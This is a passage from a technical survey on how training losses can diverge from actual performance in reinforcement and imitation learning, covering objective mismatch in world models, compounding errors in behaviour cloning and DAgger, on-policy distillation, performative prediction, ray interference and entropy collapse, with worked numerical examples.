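Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on one objective that is a lower bound on return. It builds on a standard inequality, which holds for any model if returns are positive:

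ln J ≥ average over the model's rollouts of [ln R(τ) + ln P(τ) − ln P̂(τ)]

Here P(τ) is the probability of a rollout in the real environment and P̂(τ) is its probability in the model. The difference between their logarithms penalises rollouts that are more likely in the model than in reality.

Suppose a policy has an equal chance of a return of 1 or 3, so J is 2. The bound guarantees a return of only 1.73 with an exact model, but exactly 2 with a model that gives the better outcome a 75% chance. Without the penalty, that second model would predict 2.5. The best model under this objective is therefore optimistic by design, and the penalty corrects for the optimism.

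The real transition probabilities are unknown, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real steps from predicted ones. If the classifier gives a step a probability c of being real, the penalty term is ln(c/(1 − c)), which is −1.39 at c = 0.2. In a small grid world whose model was too coarse to represent obstacles, the agent reached its goal with this term but tried to go through a wall without it.

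On simulated robots, however, the term hurt performance because it discouraged the policy from exploring where the model was still inaccurate. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new training objective for the model, so the guarantee no longer holds. On three locomotion tasks, this version performed about as well as MBPO, a leading method that trains its model by likelihood, and on four manipulation tasks it performed better. They also tried a value-aware loss and a value-weighted likelihood on one manipulation task, and both performed poorly.

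### Do current world models still show the mismatch?

Many recent world models predict a compressed representation of the next image instead of its pixels. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested one such model, LeWorldModel. They continued its training for five epochs on each task, with three random seeds, and converted its predictions into physical positions so that the errors were easy to interpret.

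On a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by a further 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints from these four epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Success also stayed flat in regions with little training data, where it had started at 80%, so it did not level off just because the task had become too easy to show an improvement. On a navigation task, a 93% cut in error produced no detectable gain.

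Prediction error and planning performance could still be modestly related. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation cannot resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points, and the fifteen checkpoints' errors covered a narrow range. In the first epoch, lower prediction error did accompany better planning, so prediction error may still help identify a poor model.

Whether a more accurate model improves planning also depends on the horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three LeWorldModel checkpoints whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. More accurate checkpoints planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The checkpoints also differed in how much history they received, which may explain part of the result.

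*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studies the same navigation task, where planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. It concludes that the model already contained the information needed for the longer trips and attributes the failure to the planner's objective. If this is right, more accurate predictions would not have helped.

Planners can also exploit a model's errors directly. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) took recorded steps, set the state that followed each one as the goal, and searched for an action that the model predicted would reach it. The search found actions with a lower predicted error than the recorded action, but they ended farther from the physical goal.

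Measurements taken inside a learned model can also fail to reveal that a policy is exploiting it. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy for a ten-hero battle game trained on long episodes generated by a learned model. The policy learned to stop fighting and won fewer real games, but no measurement inside the model tracked the decline. The model was well calibrated on its original data, yet on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls. The remedy was to keep retraining the model on the policy's newest real games and to penalise the policy for moving far from the version that had done best in real games so far.

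Similar problems affect models that generate video. *World-in-World* (2025) tested whether such models helped agents complete tasks, and found that good visual quality did not guarantee success. How well the video responded to the agent's actions mattered more. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual quality, but specialised robot models were more than three times as good at predicting trajectories.

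*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) constructed groups of models with nearly the same total error but different errors on the information that planning uses. Planning success was only weakly related to total error but closely related to error on that information. The ranking of the models could also change with the task, so no single accuracy score could have ranked them correctly for every task.

Exploitation is not inevitable, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing upright, and found only small differences over three seeds with ten episodes each. This is probably because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have less time to accumulate before it observes the real state again.

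## Imitation loss and errors that compound over an episode

An agent can also learn without reward by copying an expert. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, supervised learning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The loss is usually cross-entropy for discrete actions, such as button presses, and squared error for continuous ones, such as steering angles. The labels are fixed, so this loss avoids the moving targets of bootstrapping, but it averages over the states the expert visited, which can differ from those the learner visits.

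For example, a cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb sees a view that the expert never recorded. Its next action is less reliable there and may take it further off course.

### Error rate times horizon squared

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss of return can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the share of the expert's states in which it picks a different action from the expert. Then

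learner's cost − expert's cost ≤ T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that this mistake comes at step t is at most the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. In the worst case the learner never recovers, which adds at most T to its total cost. The error rates sum to Tε over all the steps, so the extra cost is at most T²ε.

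With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or the whole episode. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

A learner can lose that many steps. Suppose it always errs at the first step of a 100-step episode but would choose correctly in every later state on the expert's path. Its error rate on the expert's path is only 1%, but if it never recovers, it loses all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average. The same error rate can therefore mean 1, 37 or 100 lost steps, depending on when the mistakes happen and whether the learner can recover.

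### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a policy by behaviour cloning. It then runs that policy, records the states the policy reaches, and has the expert label each one with the action to take. It adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

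The loss now covers the states the learner reaches. Let ε be the error rate on those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can lower the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's expected return is then at most uTε below the expert's. The proof compares the expert with a series of hybrids, in which the learner acts for the first step, the first two steps, and so on, before the expert takes over. Each hybrid differs from the one before in a single action, which lowers the expected return by at most u times the chance of an error at that step.

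If the expert can always recover from a mistake while losing only 3 units of return (u = 3), a 1% error rate over 100 steps lowers the return by at most 3. But if a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as the episode length T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

DAgger also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one policy's loss on the states it visits is close to the lowest loss any single policy could achieve on all the collected data. That loss may still be high if the network is too simple to copy the expert. The expert must also remain available throughout training, which is often expensive or impossible.

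### Exposure bias in language models

Language model pretraining is also behaviour cloning, with the next token as the action and the writer of the training text as the expert. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the human text before it, but during generation the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. Suppose the outputs are 0 or 1, the error rate is 1%, and a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it. If the model is always given the correct previous output, it gets 1 in 100 outputs wrong on average. If it is given its own previous output instead, the chance that output t is wrong is (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2, so it gets about 29 of the first 100 outputs wrong on average.

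Exposure bias also affects distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. In the ordinary version, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* acknowledges DAgger as an inspiration. The teacher's grade for a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

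If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The average grade over the student's own text is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is highest, at zero, when the two models agree.

In one of the lab's examples, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan using only arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. A reward based only on the final answer would have shown that the attempt failed, but not where.

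### Results of on-policy distillation

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) explain the link with DAgger in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. If the student generates the text and learns by cross-entropy to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, the method is a form of DAgger. If the student instead minimises the KL divergence described above, the update is a policy gradient with the teacher's grades as rewards.

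One study trained a student model with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using teachers with 4 billion and 8 billion. For the same number of training steps, training on text written by the student raised average accuracy by 1.80 percentage points more than training on text written by the teacher. The gain was 3.55 points when the training texts were 4,096 tokens long, which implies almost no gain in the other setting, where they were 128 tokens long. A larger gain on longer texts is what one would expect if errors compound.

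Training on the student's text takes more compute, because the student must keep writing new answers while the teacher's can be reused. In a test with short texts and equal computing power, the teacher's text gave better results. Using the teacher's grades as rewards gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy, but it made the student's answers less varied. In one comparison, the student trained on these rewards then fell from about 45% to 36% during further reinforcement learning, while the one trained with cross-entropy rose from about 40% to 45%.

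In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with far less computation. After ordinary distillation, a model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab, which cites these figures, used on-policy distillation in its own experiment to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates, by extrapolating a trend, that ordinary distillation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation.

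The method has since spread. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on text the model generated itself, graded by more than ten specialised teacher models. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation earlier in training, by having the student continue passages from its training corpus for up to 512 tokens.

Agreement with a teacher is still only a proxy for correct answers. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained each of five reasoning models to match a copy of itself that had extra information, such as the solution to the problem. This lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms.

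### When longer episodes do no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning need not get worse as episodes get longer. They study log-loss, which is cross-entropy summed over the episode.

A simplified version of the argument assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that returns lie between 0 and R. Let ℓ be the learner's average total log-loss over one of the expert's episodes. The learner then has a probability of at least e^(−ℓ) of copying every action in the episode. If it does, it earns the same return as the expert, and otherwise it loses at most R. Therefore

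expert's return − learner's return ≤ R × (1 − e^(−ℓ))

If ℓ is 0.01, the learner loses at most 1% of R, however long the episode is and even if it never recovers from a mistake.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which fixes the error rate per step. If the log-loss is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, ℓ is 1 and the learner could lose 63% of R. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations. They prove that if the learner chooses among N policies by minimising the log-loss on n demonstrations, then with 95% probability it loses at most

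8R × ln(40N)/n

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 14% of R, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R grows linearly with the length of the episode, so the bound also grows linearly rather than quadratically.

The result requires the expert's policy to be one of the candidates. It also relies on using the same network at every step, because with a separate policy for each step, ln N would grow with the length of the episode. If the expert's policy is stochastic, the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically.

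Foster and colleagues prove that, under the favourable conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this guarantee for every set of candidate policies. They also cloned experts on the simulated robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, and found that the share of return lost did not grow with episode length.

Language-model distillation usually doesn't meet these conditions. A student with 0.6 billion parameters probably can't copy a much larger teacher exactly, and the teacher samples its tokens at random. So the gains Zhao and colleagues found from using the student's own text don't contradict the theorem.

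### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument for log-loss depends on the learner copying the expert's actions exactly, which is possible with button presses but not with torques. If the expert applies a torque of 1.000 and the learner applies 1.001, the learner has not copied the action exactly. The effect on return then depends on whether the policy and the environment shrink small errors or magnify them.

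Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances die out quickly both with no control and under the expert's control. In their examples, the demonstrations are consistent with two different systems, and the expert's way of correcting a deviation in one makes it worse in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the demonstrations.

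Their main result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or that add the same kind of noise in every state. In the worst case, the error when such a policy runs for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, even one that knows the reward.

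This is a worst-case result, and many tasks are easier. Foster and colleagues found no growth with episode length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around its usual path.

More complex policies can help too. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, it had less error than an ordinary cloned policy, and carrying out four or eight predicted actions at a time reduced the error further. But doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. If the system is unstable without the expert, no method that learns only from demonstrations can prevent the error from growing exponentially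 in the worst case.

### Neighbouring checkpoints with very different returns

Amplified errors can also make the return swing during a single training run. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert on Walker2d under nearly ideal conditions. They used 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic simulator and expert, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the return changed sharply, even from one update to the next.

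When a good checkpoint's parameters were moved slightly in two gradient directions, the loss changed almost linearly, while the return jumped up and down irregularly. The loss therefore could not be used to distinguish good checkpoints from bad ones.

Block and colleagues trace the swings to gradient noise from small batches. This noise barely affects the prediction of any single action, but its effects build up over a long rollout. Larger networks, stronger regularisation and even fresh demonstrations at every step did not stop the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them, but made training much slower.

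Averaging the parameters over many updates worked better. An exponential moving average might keep 99% of the old average after each update and add 1% of the new parameters. If the noise in the parameters were independent from one update to the next, this would reduce its standard deviation to about 7% of the original. The real reduction is smaller because each set of parameters carries over noise from the one before. Still, the averaged policies had much steadier returns across a range of tasks and networks, with almost no extra computation. Preliminary experiments with language models also showed a benefit.

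### Controller settings can reverse the ranking

How much an error grows also depends on the controller that carries out the policy's actions. Many robot policies output a target position for each joint, and the controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring with a damper. Engineers set the stiffness and damping with numbers called gains.

*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) compared controller gains by converting the same demonstrated movements into target positions for each setting. Soft, heavily damped controllers led to higher imitation loss but also higher success rates. Part of the reason is that a softer spring needs a more distant target to produce the same force. A force of 10 requires a target 0.1 units away at a stiffness of 100 and 0.2 units away at 50. But an error of 0.01 in the target changes the force by 1 with the stiffer spring and by only 0.5 with the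 softer one.

Seo (2026) developed a theory of this effect in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*. The bound on the chance of failure depends on the loss multiplied by an amplification factor, which the gains determine. For a single joint with random errors of intensity σ² in its targets, the variance of the position error is

σ² × stiffness/(2 × damping)

Doubling the stiffness and halving the damping therefore makes the variance four times as large.

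Seo also trained policies to pick up a simulated can, with three runs for each setting. A rollout counted as a failure if the joints strayed too far from the expert's path.

| Controller | Validation loss | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, high damping | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, high damping | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, low damping | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, low damping | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest loss failed most often. However, each setting has its own target positions, so the losses measure errors on different labels. With the gains fixed, reducing the loss tightens Seo's bound, so this result doesn't mean that a lower loss is harmful with a given controller.

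Bronars and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could succeed with any of the controller gains after suitable tuning. They suggest that a policy trained on its own experience may learn to compensate for the controller.

### 930 rollouts on a real robot arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested how well offline measures predict success on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling compared four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and held out another 25 demonstrations for validation.

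ACT predicts a sequence of actions directly. Diffusion Policy generates actions by removing noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a related method called flow matching, which learns the direction from noise to the demonstrated actions. Cowling ran 82 trained models on the arm for 930 rollouts in total, and separately scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs of the first three policies.

The two offline measures were the loss, which is the policy's training objective, and the action error, which is the average difference between the policy's final actions and the demonstrated ones. For ACT, the two are nearly the same. The table shows how they changed on held-out demonstrations between the first and last checkpoints, for models trained on 200 demonstrations. The last column covers models trained on any number of demonstrations.

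| Policy | Final loss as a multiple of first | Change in action error | Rollouts in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.0 | −2% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 4.7 | −29% | 96% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | 5.3 | −18% | 9% |
| SmolVLA | 2.0 | −12% | 47% |

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the loss rose while the actions became more accurate. Training adds a random amount of noise to demonstrated actions, and the loss measures how well the network removes it, averaged over all noise levels. Cowling suggests that after long training the network pulls any noisy input towards actions it has memorised. In a new situation, this makes many of the individual corrections wrong, which raises the loss. But the robot carries out only the final result of the corrections, which is often a memorised action that suits the situation well.

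Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run of these two policies at the first checkpoint, after 10% of the planned training. The action error at that checkpoint was up to 41% higher than at the end of training.

Action error was also a limited guide to success. For each kind of policy, models with lower action error tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not predict which would do better. Across the different policies trained on 200 demonstrations, lower action error went with less success (the rank correlation between error and success was 0.90). Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 rollouts.

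Part of this reversal comes from how the error is calculated. Actions further in the future are harder to predict, and ACT's error covered 100 future steps while Diffusion Policy's covered 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because their errors both covered 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

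Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Loss on held-out demonstrations can't detect this failure, because the human operator always moved. Keeping still can even lower the loss, since many recordings begin with a short pause in which that is the correct action.

Removing those pauses from the training data raised the success rate of matched Diffusion Policy models from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Their validation scores became slightly worse, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the two versions used different held-out frames. Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm moved, action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the two.

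Cowling also tried averaging the parameters, as Block and colleagues recommend. Two Diffusion Policy models with averaging moved the arm in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for two similar models without it, although the two pairs had nearly identical validation scores. The models came from separate training runs, so the gap in rollouts may be due to chance. Averaging made no clear difference to π0.5 or to Diffusion Policy without the pauses.

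The study covers one task on one arm, and most models had only ten rollouts. The room was darker than during the demonstrations, which accounts for some of the failures to move. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy moved the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but not to choose between models. The study only partly tested the advice on stopping, because it ran only the final checkpoints on the robot and so did not measure whether success rose as action error fell.

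## What happens when a policy generates its own training data

A cloned policy performs poorly in states that are missing from its expert's demonstrations. Most reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the policy collects its own data, but no expert labels those data. They include the reward for the action the policy took, but not the rewards for the actions it didn't take.

Training is therefore a loop. The policy acts, and its actions determine which states and rewards enter the dataset. Gradient descent then changes the policy to lower a loss on that dataset. The new policy acts differently, so it produces a different dataset. This loop can correct a policy's mistakes or make them permanent.

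### Why losses from different rounds are not comparable

Write L(θ, d) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on data with state distribution d. Between two rounds of training, the reported loss changes by

L(θ₂, d₂) − L(θ₁, d₁) = [L(θ₂, d₁) − L(θ₁, d₁)] + [L(θ₂, d₂) − L(θ₂, d₁)]

Gradient descent optimizes only the first bracket, which is the improvement on the old data. The second bracket is the effect of switching to new data.

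In the earlier environment with states A, B and C, the network erred only in C, by 2. Its average error was 0.5 under the cautious policy, which spent 25% of its time in C. Suppose training cuts the error in C to 1.5, and the policy shifts from cautious to bold, spending 69% of its time there. The first bracket is −0.125 and the second is +0.66, so the reported loss doubles to about 1.04, even though the network is more accurate and the policy's return almost triples.

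The lowest achievable loss can also change with the policy. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.1 and another pays 1 with probability 0.6. Even a perfect prediction of the average reward has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on the first machine and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the second. A policy that switches to the second machine therefore earns six times as much on average, while its lowest achievable loss nearly triples. Loss can also fall just because the policy now visits states where outcomes are easier to predict.

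### A learner that never finds out it is wrong

Suppose arm A of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. A greedy learner tries each arm once, and from then on picks the arm with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, it gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Its estimate for A is then 0, while its estimate for B will drift from 1 towards 0.5. Because an average that includes a 1 can never fall to 0, the learner never tries A again.

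The learner's squared prediction error on its own data approaches 0.25, the lowest possible for B's rewards. Its estimate for A is still wrong by 0.6, but this adds nothing to the loss because no new data come from A. The learner loses 0.1 reward per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps.

A greedy learner avoids the actions it underestimates, but it tries the ones it overestimates and so corrects those errors. Suppose it knows that A pays 0.6 on average, and a few lucky pulls have raised its estimate for B to 0.9. It chooses B, sees it pay about half the time, and goes back to A once its estimate for B drops below 0.6.

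Exploration fixes this. If the learner picks an arm at random on 10% of its steps, it pulls A about 50 times in 1,000 steps, which is usually enough to show that the estimate of 0 is wrong. Once it prefers A, the random choices lower its average reward per step by only 0.005.

### Stable is not the same as best

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of such loops for predictions that affect their own outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

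Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using model θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ), so θ affects both the loss on each example and which examples appear. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data would not change it.

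A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction influences the coin, so the true probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.25θ. At θ = 0, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining moves θ to 0.2. The true probability is then 0.75, so the next round moves θ to 0.25, and further rounds raise θ until it settles at 0.267. The prediction and the true probability are then both 0.767, and the squared error is 0.179.

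At θ = 0.4, the model predicts 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8. The prediction is wrong by 0.1, but the coin has become more predictable, so the squared error is only 0.170. Retraining would move the model away from θ = 0.4, because a prediction of 0.8 has a lower loss on those data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if the data change only slightly when the model changes. If the change in the data is small enough, that point is also close to the optimum. Otherwise retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

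Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable point retraining can converge to may have the highest loss of any point, and that the gap between its loss and the lowest can be arbitrarily large. In one instance of their construction, θ lies between −10 and 10, the data always equal z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. At θ = 8, z is 6 and the loss is −16. Retraining on those data gives θ = 6, which lowers the loss on them to −18. But when θ changes to 6, z falls to 4.5 and the loss rises to −9. Every round lowers the loss on the data just collected, but the loss ends up higher than before once the data respond to the new θ. Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest possible value. The lowest possible loss is −25, at θ = −10 and θ = 10.

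Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. We can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal we must compare it with every other model, each on its own data. A loss that has stopped falling over many rounds is therefore at most evidence that the model is stable.

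Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, in which the policy is the model and the visited states and actions are the data. The learner stuck on arm B is stable, because no other estimates have a lower loss on rewards from B alone. Arm A would give it a higher reward and a slightly lower minimum squared error (0.24). The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data it generates. But for the machines that pay with probability 0.1 and 0.6, the optimum for prediction error is to play the worse machine, so finding the optimum is only useful if the loss reflects return.

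If the loss is minus the return, performative risk is −J(θ). The exact policy gradient accounts for how θ changes the data, so it does not stop at a point just because it is stable. Methods that fit one batch thoroughly before collecting the next are closer to retraining. The theorems don't transfer directly to deep reinforcement learning because neural-network losses do not generally curve upward everywhere.

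### One skill can starve another

Learning can stall for a long time even with the exact policy gradient, because a policy learns little about a skill it rarely performs. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a task with two situations and two actions, where a different action earns a reward of 1 in each situation. Let u be the probability of the right action in one situation. The policy gradient for that skill is proportional to u(1 − u), while the gradient of a supervised cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − u. At u = 0.01, the supervised gradient is 100 times as strong, because a supervised learner is always shown the right action, while the policy has to sample it to earn the reward.

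This slows down a single skill. The problem becomes worse when two skills share parameters. In the example, one shared parameter makes the same action more likely in both situations, so a change that helps one skill hurts the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). In the limit of small steps, training changes the success rates at the speeds

2a² − ab for J₁, and 2b² − ab for J₂

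If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3, they change at speeds of −0.003 and +0.069, so the weaker skill gets worse even though the program is maximising the sum of both. By the time the stronger skill is almost perfect, the weaker one may have a success rate of 0.01. It then improves at a speed of only 0.0002, compared with 0.125 at a success rate of 0.5. Total return never falls, but it can stay nearly flat for a long time.

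In simulations that started from low performance, the speed was below 0.00001 at some point in a fifth of the runs. With eight skills, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each flat stretch lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The effect disappeared when the researchers used separate parameters for each skill, trained with supervised labels, or collected data with random actions. They note that even 10% random actions keep the learning signal from vanishing at u = 0, and that some of them were surprised that off-policy data helped.

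Schaul and colleagues proved their results for small bandit problems and acknowledge that many large agents show no such plateaus. Something similar may still happen in larger games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues suggest that it did for an agent that swapped one skill for another in Craftax.

### Entropy collapse in language models

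A language model can lose useful strategies even when they don't conflict with each other. The entropy of a policy is the average of −ln π over its own actions. It is zero if the policy always does the same thing and higher if it varies its actions. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy during training, which leaves the model giving nearly the same answer every time.

Suppose a model answers a problem with strategy X 60% of the time, strategy Y 20% of the time and a wrong method otherwise. X and Y always succeed. If each strategy has its own parameter, the policy gradient changes that parameter in proportion to the strategy's probability times its advantage. X and Y have the same advantage, 0.2, but X is three times as common, so X's parameter grows three times as fast. When the success rate reaches 99%, the model uses X 90% of the time and Y only 9%, even though Y works just as well.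 The policy's entropy has fallen from 0.95 to 0.35 nats.

More than half of this fall was unavoidable. If X and Y had kept their ratio of three to one, entropy would still have fallen to 0.61 nats at 99% success, because a model that stops making mistakes has fewer ways to answer. Falling entropy alone therefore doesn't indicate harm. The harm comes later, if training reaches a harder problem that only Y can solve. With eight answers per problem, the chance that at least one uses Y has dropped from 83% to about 52%. If none does, every answer is wrong, and the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

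Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, looked for lost strategies in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They grouped a model's answers to mathematics problems by its internal activations and found seven candidate strategies, five of which they could trigger reliably with written instructions. On a given problem, the model usually relied on one dominant strategy. When the first group of answers was entirely wrong, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more problems than generating the same number of extra answers with the dominant strategy or ordinary sampling. Some of that advantage may come from picking the best of several alternatives, but the result shows that a model can already have the ability to solve a problem even when every answer in a group is wrong.

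They also tracked the strategies during reinforcement learning. The model began to use some of them without instructions. Instructions stopped eliciting others, which also didn't become more common in ordinary answers, so the model was losing access to them.

Their remedy divides a fixed number of answers between ordinary prompts and prompts that name a strategy, with more going to the prompts most likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. It then trains the model to give the successful answers when the prompt doesn't name a strategy. The method solved 26% of the initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for GRPO, and Cui and colleagues report that entropy stayed higher. The gains in overall accuracy were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.9% on mathematics benchmarks before training, 34.6% after GRPO and 36.9% with the new method. LUFFY, which adds expert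 solutions to the model's own answers, reached 35.0%.

An older remedy adds a bonus of λ times the entropy to the objective. If λ is 0.2, the best policy in the example gives X and Y almost 50% each and the wrong method only 0.3%. But a language model chooses among many tokens. With two right options and 100,000 wrong ones, the same bonus would give each wrong option a tiny probability, but their combined share would be 99.7%. A much smaller bonus avoids this but also does less to protect the second strategy.

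### What a policy learns from its own mistakes

The loop also has an advantage over fixed data, because a policy that overestimates an action will take it and observe the result. Suppose an agent has four actions in some state, one worth 10 and the others worth 5. The data come from another agent that takes the best action 99.25% of the time and each of the others 0.25% of the time. If the learner values one of the poor actions at 11, the error adds only 0.0025 × (11 − 5)² = 0.09 to its squared loss. But the learner's own policy would choose that action every time and earn 5 instead of 10. On data from this policy, the same error adds 36 to the loss, and gradient descent soon corrects it.

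Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much it matters that an agent generates its own training data. They trained pairs of deep Q-networks on Atari games. In each pair, an active agent played and learned as usual, while a passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but never chose an action. The two agents had the same architecture but different initial parameters. The passive agent generally did far worse. Across 57 games, the two agents eventually preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

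In a stricter test, the researchers trained an agent to play well, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then kept learning from data that the original generated. It started out as a good player, and the data came from its own initial policy, but its scores soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

This collapse also occurred without bootstrapping. When the researchers repeated the test with Monte Carlo regression, the copy's error on the data fell steadily while its play collapsed. The copy had learned accurate values for the actions in the data, but its estimates for rarely taken actions had drifted, and some had become too high.

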